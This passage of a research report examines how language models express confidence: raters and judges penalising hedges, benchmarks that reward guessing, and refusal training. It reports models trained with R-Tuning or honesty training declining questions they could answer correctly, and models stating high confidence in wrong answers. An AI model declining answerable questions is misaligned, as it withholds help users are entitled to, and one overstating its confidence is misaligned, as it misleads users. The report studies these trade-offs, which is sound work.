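Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, suspected that such comparisons hide self-knowledge because models often fail on the same questions. They looked only at questions that one model got right and another got wrong. On factual questions, a classifier using a model's own internal state predicted that model's correctness about 5% better than a classifier using another model's internal state. On mathematics it had no advantage. The models were small and newer than GPT-3, so the result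 doesn't settle what GPT-3 was doing in 2022, but it suggests that arithmetic is a poor place to look for private self-knowledge.

The 2022 experiment is good evidence that a model can learn to state its confidence in a way that partly carries over to new kinds of questions, but weak evidence that the stated confidence reflects doubt about the particular answer.

### Does hedging have to be taught?

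Fine-tuning would be unnecessary if models learned to express doubt just by predicting text. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, using a small model they trained from scratch on Classical Chinese, the literary language of premodern China. The model had 318 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. It had no post-training, so any hedging had to come from its training texts.

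Chen and colleagues first checked whether the model responded differently to true and false history. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. Across 92 prompts of each kind, average perplexity was 31 for real events and 75 for invented ones, such as a Tang emperor ordering the conquest of the Arab Empire. It was 133 when a false detail was added to a real event, as when the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying.

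The model did not express matching doubt in words. Chen and colleagues sampled its replies to questions inside and outside the scope of its training texts and counted expressions such as "not known" and "never heard of". It used them in 8.3% of replies to familiar questions and 3.5% of replies to unfamiliar ones. The likely reason is that the model learned court etiquette from the old texts, in which officials often begin with "This foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed, confident answer. The comparison comes from seven snapshots of a single training run, and Chen and colleagues call the reversal suggestive rather than definitive.

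Across those snapshots, the perplexity of invented events rose from 1.21 to 1.50 times that of real ones, while hedging on unfamiliar questions varied between about 2% and 8% with no upward trend. But the growth figures come from only three prompts of each kind, too few for even the final gap to be statistically significant. The larger test establishes that the gap exists at the end of training but provides little evidence of how steadily it grew.

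Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in older English and Japanese models. Six of the eight models they tested had higher perplexity for invented history, and none hedged significantly more on unfamiliar questions. GPT-2 XL, the largest at 1.56 billion parameters, completed a sentence about the population of Mars with "6.6 billion people".

This makes sense for base models, which learn where historians tend to write "I do not know", not where their own knowledge has gaps.

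Chen and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that small base models don't develop useful hedging by themselves, but not their broader conclusion that saying "I don't know" requires explicit training. Perplexity measured how well the model predicted the researchers' prompts, which isn't the same as doubt about an answer, and a high value may partly reflect unusual wording. Counting set phrases would also miss subtler hedges. The researchers never tried to teach the model to hedge, so they can't show that training would have connected its words to the signal.

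GPT-3 was over 100 times larger than GPT-2 XL and still poorly calibrated when first asked for its confidence, but it improved with a few thousand labelled examples or even 50 in a prompt. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that when base models answer the same question repeatedly, the share of answers that agree is a well-calibrated guide to accuracy, even without training for this. So a model often has information about its own accuracy before post-training, but still has to learn to put it into words.

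General post-training doesn't guarantee that an assistant's stated confidence will match its accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters reported near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found that prompting alone was inadequate for the open models they studied, but that training on about 1,000 graded answers gave clearly better confidence estimates.

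Some assistants may also imitate confident wording, as the Classical Chinese model imitated courteous wording. In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) estimated which training texts most affected the confidence that models stated. For OLMo2-13B, texts that were merely about confidence tended to have more influence than texts related to the question. The reverse was true for the smaller OLMo2-7B, so the problem isn't universal.

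### Prose, facts and human raters

GPT-3 stated its confidence on a separate line after a short answer, but an assistant writing a paragraph about Ada Lovelace has to decide which claims need a hedge and fit the hedges into its sentences. Later work addressed this problem. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) applied supervised training to natural hedging phrases, and *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* trained assistants to match their wording to how much their answers varied. For longer texts, *Linguistic calibration of longform generations* judged a model's confidence statements by whether they helped readers make calibrated forecasts.

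Factual details are also harder to label with a confidence level than arithmetic problems. A program can generate any number of three-digit subtractions, but a question about Lovelace's publication date doesn't belong to any obvious group of equally difficult questions. If a developer grouped it with questions about other nineteenth-century dates, the group's confidence label would be too low for famous dates and too high for obscure ones.

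Grouping by fame would help only partly, because a model may know one fact about an obscure person and not another. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama followed the fame of a topic more closely than whether the model knew the particular fact. Claude's stated confidence followed both about equally. Among obscure topics, knowing the fact raised the models' confidence but explained only about 2% of the variation in it.

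Lin and colleagues also did no further training once GPT-3 had learned to state its confidence, whereas a commercial assistant usually goes on to preference training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* found that instruction-tuning with reinforcement learning systematically breaks the calibration that base models have. It could break stated confidence too. If raters prefer "1843" to "I think in 1843", preference training will teach the assistant to drop the hedge, even when the year is a guess.

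## How raters and benchmarks reward confident guesses

Scoring could teach an assistant to drop its hedges. Human raters score its answers during preference training, and developers later score it on benchmarks, the standard tests they use to compare models. Both kinds of score can favour a confident guess over an honest "I'm not sure", although the evidence that raters dislike hedges is weaker than the evidence about benchmarks.

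### How often assistants hedged in 2023

In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues measured how nine models, including GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and Claude 2, expressed confidence (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). They asked the models 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark that covers 57 subjects, with 49 differently worded prompts, and collected about 125,000 answers. They searched the answers for 105 phrases of doubt and 76 phrases of certainty, such as "I'm confident".

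With the benchmark's standard prompt, only about 5% of answers contained a phrase expressing certainty or uncertainty, and 2% contained a hedge. Asking the models to state their certainty made both kinds of phrase far more common, but the models expressed certainty more often than they hedged. Across the other prompts, 20% of answers included a phrase of certainty and 14% a hedge.

Answers that expressed certainty were wrong 47% of the time, compared with 68% for hedged answers, so the hedges carried some information. The 47% figure excludes answers that expressed neither certainty nor doubt, and the models mostly expressed certainty only when a prompt asked them to. The figure therefore shows how badly these models judged their own confidence on request, but not how often ordinary users met a confident error.

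### How readers took plain answers

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond to these phrases. Participants played a trivia game with an imaginary assistant called Marvin and chose whether to rely on Marvin's answer or look it up later. The questions asked for the capitals of countries that few people know, so they had to go by Marvin's wording.

In the first version, 25 people saw only the opening of each reply, such as "I think it's...". They relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it expressed certainty or was a plain statement, and chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when it was hedged. Readers treated an answer without a hedge as if the speaker knew it, which supports the argument from the philosophy of assertion.

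Three further groups of 25 played 50 rounds each and learned after every round whether they had chosen correctly. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. For one group, Marvin hedged exactly when he was wrong, and players chose correctly 97% of the time. For the second group, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Players averaged 76% in those rounds and only 86% in the remaining 30, even though Marvin's wording was accurate by then. For the third group, Marvin hedged five right answers early on, and players averaged 66% at first but 98% afterwards.

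Needless hedges harmed players more than false confidence in the short run, but the damage from false confidence lasted longer. That is a reason to treat overconfidence as the worse fault, though not a strong one, because the groups were small, all the participants lived in the United States, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth. Real assistants also sometimes hedge when they are right, so real users would find it harder to learn what a hedge means.

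### Reward models and the data behind them

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model at different stages of training to find where the models' confident style came from. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and a version trained on example answers both hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The pattern reversed in text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It also reversed between the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2, but the chat version had received both kinds of training, so only the GPT-3 comparison points to human feedback in particular.

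The researchers then examined a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. They gave it questions about capitals with replies worded in 30 common ways. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged replies −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that the gap between two scores gives the odds that a rater would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The 5.9-point gap between plain and hedged replies therefore means odds of more than 300 to 1 in favor of the plain reply, and an assistant trained against such a model would soon stop hedging.

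The preference data behind this reward model also show a slight bias against hedging. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts expressing certainty. They also preferred plain texts to texts expressing certainty, by about 9%.

A tilt of 9% doesn't easily explain odds of 300 to 1. Short replies about capitals may be so unlike the training data that the reward model's scores for them are unreliable, or training may have exaggerated a weak pattern. The tilt itself may come partly from raters rejecting hedged texts for their mistakes, since writers and models hedge more when they are wrong. Counting phrases in chosen and rejected texts can't separate a dislike of hedges from a dislike of errors.

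### The same answer with and without a hedge

A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) does this by adding hedges or phrases of certainty to each of 2,000 answers to factual questions. It mainly tests automated judges, which are language models that developers use in place of human graders because they are cheaper. Each judge was given the question, the reference answer and the answer to be graded, and its only task was to mark that answer correct or incorrect.

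The table gives the share of correct answers, all originally written by GPT-4, that each judge accepted as correct.

| Judge | Plain answer | Same answer, hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

Adding a hedge made GPT-4o reject about a fifth of the correct answers it had otherwise accepted, even though it was given the reference answer. Of the five judges, only GPT-4-turbo didn't show this bias, and it became slightly more lenient. All five are now old, but a developer who picks a judge without testing it for this bias could be penalising honesty by accident.

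The effect can change which model appears better. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won only 22.8%. This result is less damning than the table, because the judge was choosing the better answer and a needless hedge makes an answer worse. The hedge in "I'm not sure, but the first prime number that comes after 50 is 53," for example, casts doubt on a correct answer without helping the reader.

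Human graders showed almost no bias. Nine people graded a sample of 100 answers, with 87.3% accuracy on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They had a reference answer and judged only correctness, while raters in preference training usually choose the reply they like better and often can't check the facts. That difference may explain why this result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding. If hedges do put raters off, giving raters the right answer and asking them to judge only correctness may be enough to prevent it.

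### Stated confidence after instruction tuning

These results come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Two 2026 papers tested whether instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, still raises stated confidence.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Stated confidence was higher in the instruction-tuned version in all nine comparisons. In the clearest case, Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy (school science questions), average stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4% while accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

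In that case, though, the tuned model was better calibrated. The base version had been badly underconfident, and calibration error fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percentage points after tuning. Calibration of stated confidence improved in six of the nine comparisons. Some of the confidence gained in tuning therefore corrects earlier underconfidence.

A bigger problem is that the tuned model's confidence hardly varied. Llama-3.1-8B's average confidence was between 90% and 92% on all three benchmarks, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. Like a blanket disclaimer, such a figure would be of little use to a reader. Calibration based on the probabilities the models gave to their answers got worse in all nine comparisons.

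Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested 30 open models and found that the calibration error of stated confidence averaged 0.287 for instruction-tuned models and 0.191 for base models. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the base models were given two worked examples while the tuned models were given only format instructions. Stated confidence correlated only weakly with internal confidence on individual questions, at 0.135 on average. Telling the models that they were doing well or badly changed their stated confidence but didn't bring it closer to their internal confidence.

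Tuning can also increase a model's internal certainty in wrong answers. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that two instruction-tuned coding models gave higher probabilities to their failing programs than the corresponding base models did. None of these studies isolates the raters' influence, because the tuned models went through several kinds of training. But they show that the problem Zhou and colleagues described persists in models released after 2023, at least in open ones.

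### Why text prediction produces wrong dates

Even perfectly fair raters would start with a model that already makes things up. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) explain why and argue that the usual benchmarks perpetuate the problem. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in May 2026, and three of its four authors have worked at OpenAI. In its opening example, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek were asked what PGGB stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion instead of saying "I don't know".

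A base model learns to write plausible text. Spelling follows patterns, so a model trained on enough text rarely misspells a word, but it can't infer an arbitrary fact like someone's birthday if the date never appeared in that text. In ordinary writing, a date nearly always follows the words "was born on", so the model supplies one anyway, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

Kalai and colleagues estimate how common such gaps are with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. In the same way, the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text indicates how many facts are missing from it. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays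 wrong. Country capitals appear often, so models rarely get them wrong.

The more general result connects writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a sorting test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can take the test if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

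$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are wrong, err with the subscript "sort" is its error rate on the sorting test, and |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to all accepted statements with the share of the training text those statements make up.

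The factor of two comes from how the test is built. Each plausible error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it will write the error more than twice as often as the error appears in the test. Wrongly rejecting true statements also leads to errors. A calibrated model has to give low-probability statements the same total probability as the training text does, and if too little of it falls on true statements, the rest falls on errors. For birthdays, wrong dates vastly outnumber right ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny and barely lowers the minimum error rate.

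The proof holds even if the training text has no mistakes and includes many examples of people saying "I don't know". As the small model trained on Classical Chinese showed, imitating such phrases doesn't teach a model where its own knowledge has gaps.

The result applies only to models with a small δ, which prediction training tends to produce. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would never be wrong, but it would be a very poor imitation of its training text. Post-training can move an assistant towards abstaining, so the theorem doesn't make confident errors inevitable in released products. It also doesn't explain every error. Models have often invented references to books and papers, even though these are mentioned many times, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network may store that kind of information poorly.

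### Why guessing wins on most benchmarks

Post-training could teach a model to admit these gaps, but most benchmarks don't reward it for doing so. They award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. Someone who guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays will get about three right and outscore someone who honestly leaves them all blank.

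Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro and GPQA (academic knowledge), SWE-bench (programming) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests out of ten. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors should get 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing invented facts.

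Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and several test mathematics or programming, where users probably care less about abstention than they do when asking about dates or drug doses. Benchmarks also influence assistants indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release. If a new method makes a model more honest but lowers its headline score, developers have a reason not to use it.

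### Charging for errors

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school exams do. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs *L* points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)L$$

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence *t*, set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

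$$L = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

The penalty is 1 point when *t* is 0.5 (0.5/0.5), 3 points when *t* is 0.75 (0.75/0.25), and 9 points when *t* is 0.9 (0.9/0.1). The table gives the expected score for answering at three levels of confidence.

| Threshold *t* | Cost of an error | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

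Someone who is 80% sure should answer under the first two penalties and abstain under the third.

The ten dates from the start of the report show the same effect. The assistant answered all ten and got seven right. If it had abstained on the four it hedged, it would have had five right and one wrong. Under ordinary grading, answering everything scores 7 points and abstaining on the four scores 5. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, both score 4. With a penalty of 3, answering everything scores −2 and abstaining on the four scores 2.

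Penalties like these are an old idea. Kalai and colleagues add that the benchmark should state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. If the penalty is unstated, the right level of caution is unclear, and developers will disagree about how large the penalty should be. Stating it lets the same model guess freely when errors lose no points and hold back when they lose 9. Kalai and colleagues also want these rubrics in the main benchmarks, because a separate honesty test is easy to ignore.

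One experiment tested which grading system would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered every model's score, from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5, for example. When the question stated a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, the safeguard raised every score, from 0.18 to 0.30 for GPT-5.

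The safeguard also helped when the researchers told the model in the question that errors carried no penalty. That result is less impressive because, in that condition, they replaced the abstention step with one that chose the better of the two answers, so the model no longer lost points by abstaining.

Stating the penalty helped even without the safeguard. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the question didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when it did. But with penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but still answered far too often.

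### Two models with similar accuracy

OpenAI's own models show how much an accuracy score can hide. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives these results on SimpleQA.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, but it is wrong almost three times as often. Any penalty above about 0.04 of a point per error would reverse the ranking. The newer model is still unreliable, since 54% of the answers it does give are wrong, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

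Most of GPT-5-mini's abstentions on SimpleQA were justified. When Kalai and colleagues reran the test, the model abstained on 63.2% of questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. After they added an instruction to guess if unsure, it abstained on only 1.5%, got 21.8% right (slightly more than o4-mini) and got 76.7% wrong. It answered roughly another 62% of the questions, but only around one in eleven of the extra answers was correct. SimpleQA is a hard test for a small model, however, and the result doesn't tell us how often the same model declines easy questions.

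### Scores in late 2026

Testers now publish scores that penalize errors. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a factual benchmark run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right answer adds (a penalty of 1), so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

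When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). On a later Artificial Analysis leaderboard, GPT-5.5 ranked first for accuracy but third for net score, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26. In a further update, GPT-6 Astra led with 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 67.

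Accuracy minus the net score is the share of wrong answers. The remaining questions are ones the model declined or only partly answered.

| Model (highest-scoring setting) | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 |

The rows may not use the same questions, because version 1.1 dropped those that had become too easy. Even so, Fable 5.2 appears to have improved on its predecessor by knowing more, since it declined to answer about as often. When it didn't get a question right, it still gave a wrong answer more than half the time instead of declining. If the penalty for a wrong answer were 9 instead of 1, the same answers would score about −29, although a model that knew about the penalty might abstain more.

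Other models behave very differently on questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, followed by a small model, LFM3-1.7B, at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question, so a low rate alone can't rule out over-abstention.

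Developers' system cards, the reports they publish alongside new models, describe the same trade-off. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without outside sources. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 60.1% of a set of hard questions correctly and said it was unsure on 12.9%. That leaves 27% wrong, about twice the share on which it said it was unsure. The model had no web search in these tests, and an assistant that can look things up should do better.

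### Objections to penalising errors

A penalty for errors encourages models to withhold uncertain answers rather than hedge them. Under the rules above, "I think in 1843" gets the same score as "1843", whether the date is right or wrong. With a penalty of 3 and 60% confidence, both have an expected score of −0.6, so the model does better by not answering. The user then doesn't get a date that was more likely right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues cite the Model Spec's ranking of outcomes, but they list only a correct answer, no answer and a wrong answer, leaving out the two hedged outcomes in between.

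They accept that the three categories are deliberately simple and want benchmarks to handle replies such as "I would guess...". OpenAI goes further and asks benchmarks to give partial credit for appropriate expressions of uncertainty. With the illustrative values from the discussion of the Model Spec, hedging the 60% answer would score higher than not answering. But a fixed discount would give every hedge the same credit, so a model would have no reason to distinguish slight doubt from strong doubt. Calibration rewards avoid this problem because they score the stated confidence itself.

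Kalai and colleagues also argue that withholding a doubtful answer may be safer than hedging it for people who ignore warnings of low confidence. Players in Zhou and colleagues' game looked up about 90% of hedged answers, but the game didn't penalise them for doing so. A busy user might check less often, so the case for withholding answers depends on who is reading and how much an error would harm them.

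*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) also points out that a refusal rate for whole answers can't detect when a reply withholds only one detail. For example, a reply about Ada Lovelace's notes could name the journal but decline to give the year. Benchmarks of single-fact questions avoid this problem, but most of what people ask an assistant isn't a single-fact question.

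A high threshold also makes a model decline some questions it would have answered correctly. If each wrong answer loses 9 points, a model that is 80% sure of each of ten answers should decline all ten, even though about eight would have been right. That may suit questions about drug doses but not a general-purpose assistant. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold.

Kalai and colleagues showed that accuracy scores give developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how strongly developers respond to it. They did not train the same model under both kinds of grading and compare the results. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than o4-mini's, so the incentive does not always determine which models developers release.

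## Training models to say "I don't know", and the known questions they then decline

Developers can also train a model to admit ignorance by putting "I don't know" into its example answers. The examples have to match what that particular model knows. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) used a model's own mistakes to decide which questions should get an "I don't know" answer, and later researchers often compare their methods with it. The method cut errors sharply, but it also made models decline questions they could have answered correctly.

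### How R-Tuning works

In ordinary fine-tuning, developers train a model on the correct answer to every question, including questions about facts it never picked up. Zhang and colleagues argued that this teaches the model to guess, since it never sees an example of anyone admitting ignorance. R-Tuning, short for refusal-aware instruction tuning, sorts the questions first:

1. The model answers every training question once.
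2. A program compares each answer with the correct one and puts the question in a "certain" set if they match and an "uncertain" set if they don't.
3. Each question becomes a training example containing the correct answer, followed by "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on both sets together.

Suppose someone asks the model when Ada Lovelace published her notes. If its answer is 1843, which is correct, the training example contains "1843" and "I am sure". If its answer is 1851, the example still contains "1843" but ends with "I am unsure".

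The main version of R-Tuning therefore teaches a hedge. A variant called R-Tuning-R teaches abstention by replacing the answer to each uncertain question with one of 16 stock phrases. Some of these phrases, such as "There is much debate" and "It is impossible to know", are poorly suited to ordinary facts. In one published example, the tuned model replies that it is impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died. He died in Paris, so the model avoided naming the wrong city but made a false claim about what can be known.

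### Results on nine datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested three open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters on nine datasets. They trained on five, including ParaRel, which asks for simple facts such as a person's citizenship, and MMLU, which consists of exam questions. They used the other four only for testing. In the most detailed experiments, they trained on half the subject areas of ParaRel or MMLU and tested on both halves. They mainly compared each trained model with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning on all the correct answers.

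"R-Tuning: Instructing Large Language Models to Say 'I Don't Know'" scored the main version of its method by average precision, which ranks a model's answers by confidence and is higher when correct answers rank above wrong ones. On unfamiliar subject areas of ParaRel, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 77.3 after R-Tuning and 64.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. But on the subject areas used in training, its scores were nearly equal (94.4 and 94.0), and the 7-billion-parameter model did worse with R-Tuning on the unfamiliar ones (74.6 against 78.1).

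The most striking results came from questions that have no answer, such as one about the lifespan of the "Leogoteo", an invented animal. The largest model declined 96% to 98% of these after R-Tuning, compared with at most 12% after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues concluded that refusal is a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks. But a model that declined every question would score 100% on this test, so the test doesn't measure whether the model still answers the questions it should. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) also gives reason to doubt the transfer, citing earlier research that found abstention learned this way carries over poorly to other domains and models.

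### The right answers that disappeared

For R-Tuning-R, Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy only on the questions the model answered. That figure rises when a model declines hard questions, even if it also declines many it would have answered correctly. They also reported how often the model answered, so the table can show how many of every 100 ParaRel questions the 13-billion-parameter model answered correctly, answered incorrectly, or declined.

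| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject areas used in training** | | | |
| Original model | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| R-Tuning-R | 38 | 6 | 56 |
| **Unfamiliar subject areas** | | | |
| Original model | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42 | 58 | 0 |
| R-Tuning-R | 23 | 7 | 70 |

On familiar subject areas, R-Tuning-R made about 28 fewer errors per 100 questions than ordinary fine-tuning, but also gave about 28 fewer right answers. Its 87% accuracy covers only the questions it answered and excludes the 56 in every 100 that it left unanswered.

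R-Tuning-R declined some questions that the original model had answered correctly. The original model was right on 42 questions in all, including about 35 (79%) of the 44 that R-Tuning-R answered. R-Tuning-R therefore declined about 7 of those 42, or 17%. On unfamiliar subject areas, where the training examples gave the model less guidance, the same calculation gives 40%.

### Two ways to measure the trade

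Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, proposed separate scores for the benefit and the cost. Both compare a model's answers before and after training. The prudence score covers questions that the model got wrong or declined before training and still doesn't answer correctly, and gives the share it now declines. The over-conservativeness score covers questions that it used to answer correctly, and gives the share it now declines. A combined honesty score averages the two after subtracting the second from 100%:

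$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\text{prudence} + (1 - \text{over-conservativeness})\bigr)$$

A model that never declines scores 50%, and so does one that always declines.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong. After training, it declines 20 of the 30 it used to get wrong (a prudence of 67%) and 11 of the 70 it used to get right (an over-conservativeness of 16%), and its other answers stay the same. The model now gives 59 right answers and 10 wrong ones, so its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 30% to 14%. The user loses 11 right answers and avoids 20 wrong ones, which is a net benefit if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

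Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often people ask questions the model can answer. If the same model knew the answers to 95 of 100 questions and declined at the same rates, it would withhold 15 right answers to prevent about 3 errors. Its honesty score would not change, because the score does not account for the proportion of known to unknown questions. This matters more as models improve, since a better model has more right answers to withhold and fewer errors to prevent.

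Yang and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat on 8,000 trivia questions. They sampled ten answers to each question and compared several ways of turning those samples into training examples. In the "fixed refusal" method, the model learned to answer a question if at least one sample was right, and otherwise to give a standard apology. The "confidence in words" method used the same rule but put a phrase such as "I'm absolutely certain that" before the answers. The "ten examples" method kept all ten samples but replaced each wrong one with the apology, so a question with nine right samples produced nine answers and one apology.

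| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No honesty training | 0% | 0% | 73.7% |
| Prompt permitting refusal | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Fixed refusal | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| Ten examples | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

The training method with the highest prudence also made the model decline the most known questions. On another set of questions, taken from Google searches, the model declined 24% of those it had previously answered correctly. Yang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 easy questions that the original model answered perfectly, and the model trained with the ten-examples method declined 9.4% of them. Training isn't the only source of over-abstention, since a prompt that merely permitted the model to refuse did worse than fixed-refusal training on all three measures.

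In November 2023, Anthropic released Claude 2.1, which it had tested for honesty on extremely hard questions (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Anthropic said the model made half as many false statements as Claude 2.0 and was "significantly more likely to demur". Graders distinguished wrong claims, such as that Montero is Bolivia's fifth most populous city, from admissions of not being sure which city is. Anthropic didn't expect a language model to answer many of the 150 questions without help. As with SimpleQA, results from a test this hard are little evidence of how often a model declines easy questions.

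### Why the training overshoots

Part of the problem is that R-Tuning sorts questions by a single attempt. If a model gets a date right in seven tries out of ten, the question has a 30% chance of ending up in the uncertain set. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, point out that lucky guesses and badly formatted answers also produce wrong labels. For example, a model might give a correct answer in a form that the grading program fails to recognise, and then learn to say "I don't know" to that question.

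A second difficulty would remain even with more attempts. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) traced it to the many pairs of questions that have similar internal representations in the model but opposite labels. For example, the model might know when one Victorian mathematician published a paper but not when her colleague did. Training then pushes it to answer one question and decline the other, although it has little basis for telling them apart. A model that can't learn the distinction may decline both.

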